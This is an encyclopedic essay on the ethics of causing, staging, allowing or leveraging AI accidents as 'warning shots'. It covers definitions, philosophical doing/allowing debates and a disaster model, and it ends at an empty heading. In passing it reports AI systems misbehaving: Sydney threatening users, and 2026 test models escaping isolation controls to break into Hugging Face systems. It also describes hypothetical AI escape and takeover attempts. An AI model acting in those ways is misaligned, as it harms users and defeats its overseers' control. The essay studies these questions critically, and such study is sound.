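# The ethics of causing, staging or allowing AI accidents as warning shots

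## What an AI warning shot is and where the idea of making one came from

Some people who build, study or campaign about artificial intelligence think that more advanced systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. They usually worry about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A capable enough misaligned system might resist correction and gather power for itself, and nobody could then undo the mistake. People with this view want governments to act before there is conclusive proof, because only the catastrophe itself would provide it. But it is hard to restrict a profitable technology based only on a forecast.

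At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives (Fortune, 2026). Russell has also passed on a private remark by the head of an AI company. Russell told NDTV that the executive thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, because governments would then regulate AI. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* carries a similar account, in which the executive expects no government to step in until such a disaster happens. The remark is second-hand and the executive is unnamed. Nothing in Russell's account suggests that the executive proposed to cause a disaster.

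*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to build advanced AI, lists a limited "Chernobyl moment" among the usual predictions, but gives reasons to doubt that one would slow the race. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think people are unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI research unless they can see harm from AI. If they are right, and if regulation could prevent a far larger disaster, the question is whether anyone may cause a smaller one, fake it, or stand by and let it happen.

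### Definitions and thresholds

In this debate, a warning shot is an AI-caused event, short of an existential catastrophe, that makes many decision-makers take the larger danger seriously. The phrase comes from the military practice of firing wide of a target to make it stop. Most writers on AI have in mind an accident that nobody arranged, although a military warning shot is deliberate.

Writers disagree about how much harm a warning shot must do. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an introductory guide to AI safety, allows for extreme damage but does not require it. Its example is a misaligned system of human-level intelligence that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it does significant harm. *Warning shot*, a reference entry from the effective altruism community, limits the term to a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about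 later catastrophes. It calls anything else that raises concern, even a persuasive book, a "warning sign", though it notes that people sometimes use the terms as synonyms. Making a warning shot in the entry's sense would therefore require causing a global catastrophe, while a failed takeover attempt would be enough under the guide's definition.

They also disagree about how many people have to change their minds. In March 2020, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked on the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for technical safety research, which warning-shot scenarios were most plausible. To count, an event had to win over more than half of the influential people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had previously doubted or dismissed existential risk from AI. His example was a system about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes, tries to take over the world and gets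 no further than North Korea. He thought such a case improbable, because the range between a system too stupid to frighten anybody and one too clever to fail seemed to him very narrow, and a system inside that range would probably see that it should wait.

An early respondent objected that the bar was too high, since COVID-19 would probably fail the same test as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity. The respondent instead predicted a series of lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling and AI assistants threatening their users. These could persuade most people that there was a serious problem with AI without convincing half of the sceptics that it could cause extinction.

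A later proposal, also from the AI safety forums, calls a warning shot "convincing" only if more than half of policy-makers come to want AI development stopped. This test concerns a policy preference and counts all policy-makers, including those who were already worried, whereas Kokotajlo's threshold concerns belief and counts only former sceptics. An event could meet Kokotajlo's threshold but not the later one, because a minister may accept that AI could kill everyone and still prefer licensing, or a national programme to build it before a rival does. The reverse could happen if politicians turned against AI out of anger over lost jobs while sceptical researchers remained unconvinced. Regulation does not in itself meet either test, and more than half of policy-makers could want a halt without managing to agree on one.

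The later proposal adds that a warning shot is useless, however many people it convinces, if it comes too late to reverse the development of dangerous systems. There may be a point after which nobody can reverse it, and people could pass that point without noticing, perhaps years before anything terrible happens.

### The term and its older relative

*What is a "warning shot"?* credits the first use of the term in AI safety to "What failure looks like", a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The article does use the term, a year before Kokotajlo's question, but the metaphor is common enough that someone may have used it in passing earlier. Christiano was describing AI systems that seek influence and occasionally fail in spectacular ways, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. He thought people would broadly understand the danger but struggle to measure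 it, and that the remedies might be expensive, so there might be no adequate response until a clear warning shot came. He added that if people did well at stopping small failures early, medium-sized warning shots might never come, and later writers built an argument on this point.

The term draws on an older idea. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, wrote that a fire alarm's function is to make it socially acceptable to leave, not to tell people there is a fire. Yudkowsky argued that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that most alarms are false. But everyone who hears an alarm knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody risks embarrassment by walking out.

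Yudkowsky's argument rests on a well-known psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those who could see others sitting still did so far less often. Yudkowsky concluded that people in this position fear looking foolish more than they fear wasting effort. He argued that no signal exists to free people from that fear when the danger is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists in the field, so there may be no point at which worrying about AGI becomes respectable. AI researchers have also predicted breakthroughs that did not come, but such false alarms would make people more reluctant to react to the next one, so on balance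 they support Yudkowsky's case.

A fire alarm and a warning shot are therefore different things, though writers mix them up. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as an example of a typical warning shot. Its example of a typical fire alarm is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided that people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. There has never been such agreement. People once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as signs that AGI was near, and AI passed each one without causing general alarm. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, again with no agreement about what it meant.

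A fire alarm only has to be public and have an agreed meaning. It need not hurt anybody or even show that AI is dangerous, whereas a warning shot has to provide evidence of danger. Yet much of what people hope to get from a warning shot is what Yudkowsky thought an alarm provides, the knowledge that everyone else has seen it too. A near miss that only a few engineers know about may be excellent evidence but useless as an alarm. A trivial failure that fills the newspapers may work very well as an alarm while providing no useful evidence of danger.

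### Gwern's objection

All these definitions assume that people will recognise a warning shot when they see one, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts. Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can seem like a warning shot to one person and an unimportant, easily patched bug to another. Gwern thinks the popular demand for a warning shot is circular, because it amounts to people saying they will believe in a risk once an event makes them believe in it.

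Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney produced manipulative messages and threats, including threats to kill users or report them to the police. Some observers saw this as an early example of a system its makers could not control, but most people found it funny because they knew the chatbot could not carry out its threats. Microsoft patched it, users made memes and songs about it, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was still posting "FREE SYDNEY". Users also reported similar personae in later models from other companies, perhaps because those models had trained on text about Sydney, but by then the behaviour was no longer news.

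Gwern argues that this happened because early signs of danger come from weak systems, whose attempts at something sinister look clumsy or even endearing. A small child who coldly threatens an adult is funny too, but only because nearly all children grow up into decent adults. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI. Near misses are also ambiguous. The Cold War's nuclear close calls can be taken as evidence that the world was lucky or, since no nuclear war followed, that the danger was always exaggerated. Staff often draw the second kind of conclusion before an industrial accident. Investigators then find a long series of earlier faults that the staff had learned to live with because nothing bad had happened yet.

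The objection is strongest against near misses, and Gwern defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happened. Several of the definitions above allow for many deaths, which nobody would find adorable, but people would still disagree about what such an event meant. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that if an AI system malfunctioned and killed a small number of people, those who profit from AI might present it as a technical glitch that engineers could fix. The charge of circularity is also somewhat overstated. We can reasonably call an event a warning shot after it has changed people's minds, just as we can call a book influential after people have read it. But this definition can't help anyone recognise a warning shot in advance. That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to produce one, because they can cause an event but can't decide what other people will conclude from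 it.

A case from 2026 supports Gwern's point, and it involved actions as well as words. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Others disagreed. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, quotes the security specialist Cris Thomas, who blamed the people who had designed the experiment and lowered the guardrails. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thought that panicked commentators had accepted a story that suits the industry, when the agents were simply "not properly restricted".

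These three accounts differ less on the facts than they seem to. OpenAI also wrote that the models had been running with reduced safeguards. The disagreement is over whether the lesson concerns what AI can now do or how carelessly a company behaved, and more detail about the incident might not settle it. OpenAI's choice of words also doesn't show that the episode met Kokotajlo's threshold, because an event becomes a warning shot only if a great many people outside the company take it as one.

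### From waiting for a warning shot to making one

The idea of making a warning shot grew out of worries that one might not come, or might come too late. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that, other things equal, it is better for warning shots to happen early, because weak systems are easier to control and the world has more time to work out what went wrong. Carlsmith did not think early warnings would necessarily be enough. They may draw attention to a problem without leading to solutions, and they may become rarer as systems become more capable, even if the underlying problem remains. A lack of warning shots would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Carlsmith did not propose causing, staging or allowing accidents, but a reader who accepts that an early warning is better than a late one, and that none may come unaided, could easily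 wonder whether somebody should make one happen.

Some ways of taking that step are harmless. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how to set up "controlled scenarios" that would serve as convincing warning shots. It lists this alongside questions about incident reporting and emergency response, and does not call for hurting or deceiving anyone. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have proposed using accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred believe this strategy is new in the debate about existential risk from AI, but they point out that social movements have long faced the same choice. Socialists have argued over whether reforms that ease workers' lives also weaken the demand for deeper change, and campaigners for civil rights and for animals have had similar disputes.

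Deliberately causing an accident is a much rarer suggestion. It appears mostly in forum posts, comments and private conversations, and very few people have defended it in print. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who discussed it in 2024, called it a "fringe theory". With so few published defences, the idea is easy to misreport, since a hope that some event will prompt governments to act can be mistaken for a plan to cause one.

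The question mainly concerns two groups, advocates and developers. Advocates are the researchers and campaigners who want AI restricted. They usually don't control a dangerous system, and they mainly risk their credibility. Developers are the companies that build the systems, and their staff. They decide which safeguards to use, and others expect them to prevent harm, so they can allow an accident in a way that most advocates cannot. They are also under commercial pressure. In Noema, Russell writes that investors would dismiss a chief executive who stopped releasing new systems until the control problem was solved, and that no good would come of it. Some people belong to both groups, such as a safety researcher at an AI company who wants governments to slow the whole industry down.

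What either group may do depends partly on moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing or deceiving people, can be wrong even when they would lead to better results. A consequentialist would have to estimate what a provoked accident would achieve, and what else it might cause, before ruling it out. Most deontologists would first want to know what the people harmed had agreed to, though many allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, as they may be when human extinction is at risk.

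## Causing, staging, allowing and using an accident: four different acts

Deontologists and consequentialists need to know which act they are judging before they can usefully disagree about making a warning shot. An engineer who sabotages a safeguard, a campaigner who fakes a breakdown, a company that ignores a defect and a lobbyist who cites a recent accident may all want the same law. But they harm different people, or nobody, and only some of them have to deceive anyone. The table below separates these acts and also includes hoping for an accident, which is an attitude rather than an act, because people often discuss it alongside them.

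| | What it is | Whom it harms | Whom it deceives | What the agent intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked accident | A real AI harm that someone brings about on purpose so that others will react to it | The victims of the accident | Usually the public and officials, who take it for a spontaneous failure | Both the accident and the reaction |
| Staged incident | An event that someone arranges to look like a spontaneous AI failure, while concealing the arrangement | Perhaps nobody directly | Everyone who takes it for real | That people believe something false and act on it |
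| Allowing an accident | Not preventing an AI harm that one could have prevented and that others expected one to prevent | The victims of the accident | Often those who trusted the agent to step in | Varies: the agent may want the accident or merely put up with it |
| Accident leveraging | Using an accident that has happened anyway to win a ban or regulation | Nobody further | Nobody, if the agent describes the accident honestly | That the accident leads to a law |
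| Merely hoping | Wanting an accident to happen, without making it likelier or neglecting to prevent it | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing, since a wish is not a plan |

A provoked accident nearly always involves deception as well as harm, because if the saboteur confessed, people would learn what a saboteur can do with an AI system but little about what such systems do when nobody interferes. A staged incident can also hurt people, for instance if they panic or officials divert money from a real emergency.

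Hoping for an accident is harder to judge because it leaves no trace. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Holly Elmore calls it callous to hope for disasters that would make campaigning easier. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and has often heard allies say "we just have to hope for warning shots". A commenter suggested that they could hope instead for "windows of opportunity", meaning moments when policymakers are paying attention for whatever reason. That removes some of the discomfort, but not all of it if the only window anyone can imagine is a disaster. It is more defensible to hope that, if some disaster is coming anyway, it will be small and early. The AI executive who told Stuart Russell that a Chernobyl-sized disaster was the best case may have meant only this. But an executive can prevent accidents that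 most people can't, so an executive's hoping can easily turn into allowing.

### Doing harm and allowing it

If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, a developer who leaves a dangerous fault alone may be no better than one who puts it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two influential defences of the distinction, by Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn.

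Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how the agent is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. Someone who removes a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or who doesn't step in, allows harm. The distinction is not between acting and not acting. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it, rather than allowing it to be spoiled. Foot thought that doing harm violates people's rights against interference, that allowing harm can violate only their rights to help, and that rights against interference are generally stronger.

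Quinn agreed about the rights but drew the line according to whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. He made an exception for some failures to act. Suppose you are on a train and see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't because you want to reach your destination. Quinn says that you kill this person, although you do nothing, because you want the train to keep going, and so what it does counts as your action. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only be letting the person die.

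Quinn also explained why rights against interference should be stronger. If other people could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community rather than to you. Someone who provokes an accident treats its victims this way, since the whole case for provoking it is that others would gain more than the victims lose. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's reasoning does not single out rights against interference, because favouring rights that concern the upper half of the body would also give people some say over their bodies. Fiona Woollard has tried to fill this gap by arguing that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if others must not intrude on them by doing harm and morality does not require us to put them constantly at others' service.

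### Rachels's two cousins

The best-known attack on the distinction is Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones, who also stands to gain from a cousin's death, goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He watches the child drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that "I only let him die" would be no defence. He concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance. He thought killings seem worse because the ones we hear about usually have worse motives.

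Smith's crime is close to provoking an accident, and Jones's conduct is close to allowing one. A person who notices a deadly AI fault and does nothing because deaths would help pass a law has a far better motive than Jones, but like Jones wants the harm to happen. Rachels's conclusion can also support leniency, because he was arguing that if doctors may let a suffering patient die, they may also kill the patient for the same humane reasons. By the same logic, anyone who thinks it permissible to let a small AI accident happen would have to accept causing one too, everything else being equal.

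Philosophers have answered Rachels in several ways. Scott Hill argues that the two cases don't match, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith had no chance to let him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than either Smith or Jones. Kamm thinks that if killing Smith or Jones were the only way to bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan objects to generalizing from this pair of cases. Even if the difference between killing and letting die has no effect here, it may have one in other cases, because moral factors may interact instead of adding up.

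Hill and Kamm rely on intuitions that not everyone will share. Quinn's answer assumes less and is more useful here. He distinguished how hard an act is to justify from how much blame someone deserves for doing it without justification. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. Similarly, Jones may deserve as much blame as Smith even though letting someone die is generally easier to justify than killing. The debate about warning shots is largely about whether the chance of preventing human extinction is enough justification. If Quinn is right, that chance might justify allowing a particular harm but not causing it.

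### The exchange over accident leveraging

A dispute in the journal *Philosophy of AI* depends on this distinction. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity might survive AI, one of which is a ban on research into extremely powerful systems. They think accidents are one of the most plausible routes to a ban, so preventing accidents may have the hidden downside of making a ban less likely. In the journal version, they recommend accident leveraging, which means working to raise the chance that a given accident or near accident leads to such a ban.

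Sterri and Skjelbred describe this proposal as "allowing and leveraging AI accidents as warning shots". According to them, the three philosophers argue that it might be better to let accidents happen. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They would rather use the anger that rapid automation would cause to build support for a ban. They consider this ethically dubious too, but think leveraging accidents is closer to terrorism, which uses fear for ends that may be laudable.

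In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that "nothing in our proposal supports causing accidents to happen", and that causing them would raise extra ethical issues. They want more resources to go into turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened. In a footnote, they write that everyone always allows accidents in a broad sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. They take the morally relevant sense to be a narrower one, which applies "canonically" when people would ordinarily expect the agent to help and the agent knows that it could have prevented the accident. They say that accident leveraging does not support allowing accidents in this narrower sense, "even if it raises the probability of accidents".

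Sterri and Skjelbred had written about allowing accidents, not causing them, so the footnote is the real answer to their charge. The original paper partly supports each side. It says explicitly that the hidden cost of prevention does not mean that any given accident should be allowed. Preventing one may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and it spares the people who would have been hurt. Sterri and Skjelbred's summary leaves this out. But the paper also compares licensing AI products before release with holding companies liable for accidents afterwards. It says that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to favour liability, and describes liability regimes as "less likely to prevent accidents in the first place". This reads more naturally as part of liability's appeal than as an admitted drawback, because it comes soon after a passage on the cost of preventing accidents.

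Sterri and Skjelbred were unfair about individual accidents but had reason to worry about policy. Their ethical objection concerned the likelihood of harm, and the footnote concedes that leveraging may increase it. The objection therefore still applies whether or not we call the strategy "allowing".

### Whether the narrower definition excuses too much

Cappelen and colleagues are right that "allowing" needs some limit, since otherwise anyone who takes an evening off would be allowing every accident that happens that night. They also present their two conditions as a typical case, not a complete definition. But if we use the conditions to decide who has to answer for an accident, we excuse too many people.

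The condition about knowledge would excuse a company that cancels its safety tests to avoid learning about faults. It would also excuse nearly all policymakers if the knowledge has to concern a particular accident. A minister who cuts the number of inspectors may know that more accidents will follow without knowing where they will happen.

The condition about expectation depends on whose expectations count. If only professional duties matter, Jones did not allow his cousin to die, which is absurd. Anybody would expect an adult to lift a drowning child out of the bath, so ordinary decency must count too. Expectations of AI companies are less settled. Woollard has argued that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that do not exist yet. Until those norms exist, an industry from which people expect little would rarely count as allowing anything,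 which would give companies a reason to keep expectations low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against building moral judgements into these terms. If "allowing" meant failing in a duty, it would be trivially true that allowing harm is wrong, and the definition would not help anyone work out which failures are wrong.

The footnote also leaves out acts that increase risk. The broad sense of allowing that it rejects covers people who merely fail to do their utmost. Someone who campaigns for a law that prevents fewer accidents, by contrast, takes an active step and knows what it will probably do. Such steps can be legitimate. Governments sometimes raise speed limits, and liability may itself make companies more careful because they have to pay for the damage. But anyone who takes such a step has to justify the added risk, and saying that they did not allow any particular accident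 isn't enough.

### Four invented cases

**A developer ships a model with a known flaw.** Suppose a company sells a model that orders drugs for hospitals. Its tests showed that the model sometimes confuses two doses, but the company releases it without telling anyone, and a patient dies. Foot and Quinn would probably both call this doing harm, because the release starts the harmful sequence. The low chance of an error makes no difference, since a poisoner whose dose had a one-in-five chance of failing has still killed the victim if it works. If the company released the model to make money, it was reckless. If its executives wanted a scandal that would lead to regulation, this was a provoked accident, though an outsider would have seen the same events in both cases.

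The company can also recall the model after releasing it, and in deciding whether to do so it is not a bystander. Jason Hanna and Ingmar Persson discuss people who let themselves do harm, such as someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the drinker in the afternoon. Hanna argues that, intuitively, the poisoner has to give the warning even if they could use the same time to save five strangers from drowning. If that is right, the company can't excuse its silence by saying that a scandal would save more people. It is disputed how much responsibility shifts away from the company if the model itself chooses to do harm, or if the hospital knew about the flaw and accepted the risk. A company that knew of its model's tendency and hid it can't shift much of its responsibility.

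Suppose an advocate who wants AI restricted finds a weakness in a public chatbot that criminals could exploit. An email to the company would probably get it fixed, but the advocate doesn't send one because a scandal would help the campaign. In Foot's terms, this is allowing harm by failing to prevent it. Whether it meets the definition in the footnote is unclear, since the advocate has no professional duty to the company and doesn't know that anyone will exploit the weakness. It would be clear if the company had hired the advocate as a tester.

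Even without such a contract, this looks like allowing an accident. Jonathan Bennett did not think the difference between doing and allowing mattered in itself, but he held that it is worse to contribute to a harm that one could easily have avoided, and this one is very easy to avoid. Quinn's train case may support a harsher verdict. It depends partly on whether the passenger would have minded if someone else had stopped the train. An advocate who would be disappointed to learn that another user had already reported the weakness wants the failure to happen, and is arguably using the chatbot as the passenger uses the train. The advocate also needs somebody to get hurt, or at least to come close, whereas the passenger only needs the train to keep moving. None of this applies to someone who tells the company privately and says nothing in public.

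**A funder stops paying to prevent small accidents.** A foundation has long funded a team that finds and repairs minor faults in AI systems. The trustees end the grant because they now believe that a few small accidents would alert the public to the danger. This is the most disputed of the four cases, because philosophers disagree about whether someone who removes a protection causes the harm or only allows it. Jeff McMahan imagines a woman whose accountant is about to give away a tenth of her income by mistake, which would save lives in a poor village. She phones to stop the payment, and seems only to allow the deaths, although phoning is an action. McMahan contrasts her with a man who pulls away a firefighter's net while his enemy is falling towards it, and who seems clearly to kill him.

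McMahan argues that removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided it and it either needs continuing support or has not yet begun to work. The foundation's grant meets this test, but paying someone to dismantle another organisation's finished safeguard would not. Quinn would treat both as doing harm, because the agent acts in both. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing barriers as a separate category. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

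Under the narrower definition, the foundation would probably not even be allowing accidents, because nobody expects a charity to pay for the same work forever. That seems right if the trustees have found a better use for the money, in which case they should be glad if another donor took over the team. But these trustees would have reason to be sorry, since another donor would prevent the accidents they think the public needs. They are aiming at accidents, even if the budget is the same in both cases. Cutting the team off without notice would also be harder to excuse if hospitals had come to rely on it.

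**A campaigner drafts a bill in advance and waits.** This is preparation for accident leveraging, and it appears to harm and deceive nobody. Preparing for an accident does not mean wanting one, just as a city can write an emergency plan for a train crash without wanting a crash. Preparation can also affect whether a crisis leads to new policy. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists "response availability" as one factor, because officials often choose whatever proposal is ready and looks easy. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* says that almost nobody is working on how to prepare for one. The commenter who replied to Elmore likewise suggested keeping finished proposals in reserve. Elmore agreed, but added that nobody can count on people interpreting a disaster the right way unless campaigners have already done the slow work of persuading them.

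However, a campaigner who holds back a bill until after a disaster comes closer to allowing the disaster if the bill would prevent deaths and has a real chance of passing now. Few bills have such good prospects, and people don't usually expect a private campaigner to deliver legislation, so this charge will seldom be justified. It is much stronger against a campaigner who, while waiting, lobbies to defeat a modest safety rule for fear that it would make politicians complacent. That person is trying to stop others from protecting people, and is more like the man who pulled away the net than someone who only holds back a bill.

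## The argument that a small AI disaster could prevent a larger one

The trustees who stop funding repairs and the advocate who keeps quiet about a weakness both rely on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe far larger than any AI accident so far.
2. The action that would prevent this catastrophe is not coming, or will come too late.
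3. A small AI disaster would bring that action about.
4. The small disaster would stay small.
5. No less harmful way of bringing the action about would work.

If all five premises are true, a small disaster would save far more people than it hurt. Concluding that someone may therefore cause one requires a further moral assumption, that saving many people justifies harming a few. Deontologists reject this assumption or accept it only within limits. A campaigner who cites an accident that has already happened does not need all five premises, and can believe that governments might have acted anyway and that accidents often get out of hand. Someone who plans to cause an accident needs all five to be true of that particular accident.

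The argument doesn't need the premise that catastrophe is likely. A 5% chance of human extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, so even a slight reduction would matter a great deal. The relevant evidence is about how well people can control systems more capable than themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith's best guess is that it will be very difficult to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways. But he also thinks people might well contain and correct the failures before they add up to a catastrophe. If so, ordinary failures may prompt much of the response that the argument assumes won't come.

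Laws and treaties adopted without a disaster are evidence against the premise that governments won't act until one happens, but only if those measures are strong enough to help prevent the larger disaster. A government can regulate chatbots for years without doing anything about the risk of extinction. The premise is also a forecast, and it could be wrong because public opinion can shift for other reasons. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, says that a new kind of AI that acts on its own initiative might frighten people enough to prompt action, or that some social effect of AI might turn them against it. The site accompanies the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

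Past responses to disasters are the main evidence on whether a small one would bring the right action, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for success, including that people blame AI for the event and respond by wanting less AI development rather than more. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Elmore expects any deaths to be "for nothing", because the link to AI would be unclear. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of people who doubt that AI is a serious threat. Even a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people would raise their estimate of the danger only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

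The harm may also not stay small. Carlsmith points out that a collapsed bridge does limited damage, while a virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads and gets harder to contain. He thinks a power-seeking AI would be more like the virus. The premise that the harm stays small also conflicts with the one before it, because the disasters most likely to move governments are severe. A severe disaster could also hinder governments. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI-caused pandemic that keeps them too busy to restrain AI, while AI companies carry on at nearly their usual pace.

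To show that nothing less harmful would work, someone would have to rule out many alternatives that don't require anyone to die. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that an AI slowly gathering resources by itself, or trying something misaligned and failing, might serve as a warning shot. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds several more examples, such as employees of AI companies speaking out together, or a company catching a system as it tries to copy itself outside the company's computers.

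*If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI weak enough to cause a survivable disaster will not look much like a superintelligence, so people could easily draw some other lesson from the disaster. If they did respond by halting the race to superintelligence, this would probably be because they had already started to worry about it. A small disaster is therefore most likely to work where campaigners have already persuaded many people, which is also where it is hardest to argue that only a disaster would work.

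### The inspiring-disasters model

The best-known attempt to put this kind of argument into mathematics is "The Case for Inspiring Disasters", which stecas published in 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. It is not mainly about AI. Commenters complained that the title sounded like a call to inspire disasters, when the subject was disasters that inspire people. The post is now called "Cause Prioritization in Light of Inspirational Disasters".

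In the post, stecas argued that a disaster may not be worth preventing if humanity can recover from it and it leads people to prevent something worse. The main example was COVID-19. By 6 June 2020, researchers had submitted more than 130,000 papers and preprints about the virus, and stecas expected governments to prepare much better for later pandemics. Another example was the Second World War, which stecas credited with the creation of the United Nations. If that war had come several decades later, stecas suggested, countries might have fought it with large nuclear arsenals.

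The model has two kinds of disaster. A terminal disaster causes human extinction, and an endurable one does not. Each kind follows a Poisson process, so disasters happen at random and independently of one another, at some average rate. The severity of each endurable disaster is drawn from an exponential distribution, which makes mild disasters common and severe ones rare. If the severity passes a threshold, people respond, and the rates of both kinds of disaster fall closer to a base rate that no response can reduce.

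stecas set the rate parameter of the exponential distribution (λ) and the threshold (α) to 1, and the fraction of risk above the base rate that remains after a response (γ) to 0.99. The base rate was 0.05 for ε, the rate of endurable disasters, and 0.02 for τ, the rate of terminal ones. In the simulations, civilisations that started with more endurable disasters survived much longer on average, whatever their starting rate of terminal disasters.

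It helps to work through one step by hand. The chance that a disaster passes the threshold is e to the power of −λα, which is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The other 63% change nothing. When a disaster does pass, the new rate is

base rate + 0.99 × (old rate − base rate).

Suppose the rate of terminal disasters starts at 0.10 a year. The excess is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. One inspiring disaster removes 1% of this excess, leaving 0.0792, so the rate falls from 0.10 to 0.0992. If nothing else changed, humanity's expected survival time would rise from 10 years to about 10.08 years, a gain of about a month.

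A large gain therefore requires many disasters. Halving the excess takes 69 that pass the threshold, or about 188 endurable disasters in all, before a terminal one occurs. With one endurable disaster a year, the average civilisation in this example would survive for about 10.3 years instead of 10. To double its expected survival to 20 years, it would need to start with around 35 endurable disasters a year, about 13 of them severe enough to inspire a response. The model gives almost no support to the idea that a single accident could save humanity, though it might suit a world with constant minor disasters.

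The result would be very different if people learned more from each disaster. If one inspiring disaster removed half the excess, the terminal rate would fall from 0.10 to 0.06, and expected survival would rise to nearly 17 years. The result therefore depends heavily on γ, and stecas chose its value for illustration rather than estimating it from history.

The model's assumptions also mean that extra endurable disasters can only help. In the model, these disasters never make a terminal disaster more likely, and they never become terminal themselves, however severe they are. Their victims do not count against the result, because the simulations measure only how long civilisation lasts. The simulations can therefore show how much endurable disasters would help if the assumptions were true, but not whether they would help in reality.

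### What stecas did and did not recommend

In the comments, stecas denied wanting anyone to cause disasters on purpose. The post is about which risks are worth the money and effort to prevent. It also says that the argument does not weaken the case for working on risks likely to be terminal, such as AI. It makes similar exceptions for nuclear war, which might not inspire a successful response, and for climate change, where the harm comes long after its cause.

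In a post, stecas listed problems that it might be counterproductive to work on, and called the list highly speculative. It includes two kinds of AI accident: safety failures in self-driving cars and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The post grew partly out of a conversation about whether cars full of faults would make people take AI safety research more seriously. It tentatively suggests that it might be better to let some small AI accidents happen, but it would be wrong to cite stecas as someone who wants to provoke AI accidents or wants people to stop working on existential risk from AI.

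The argument seems to support causing small disasters as well as allowing them. Some commenters found the post callous, and stecas answered that letting many people die to spare a few would be more inhumane. If only the totals matter, causing the smaller disaster would be just as good as allowing it. stecas also offered a variation on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading down one of two branches and will stop only when it hits the people there. stecas thought that even a follower of Kant should not divert it towards the branch where more people are likely to be standing. The comparison works if some disaster is coming anyway and the only question is how large it will be. But an accident that somebody arranges would not otherwise have happened.

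### The commenters' objections

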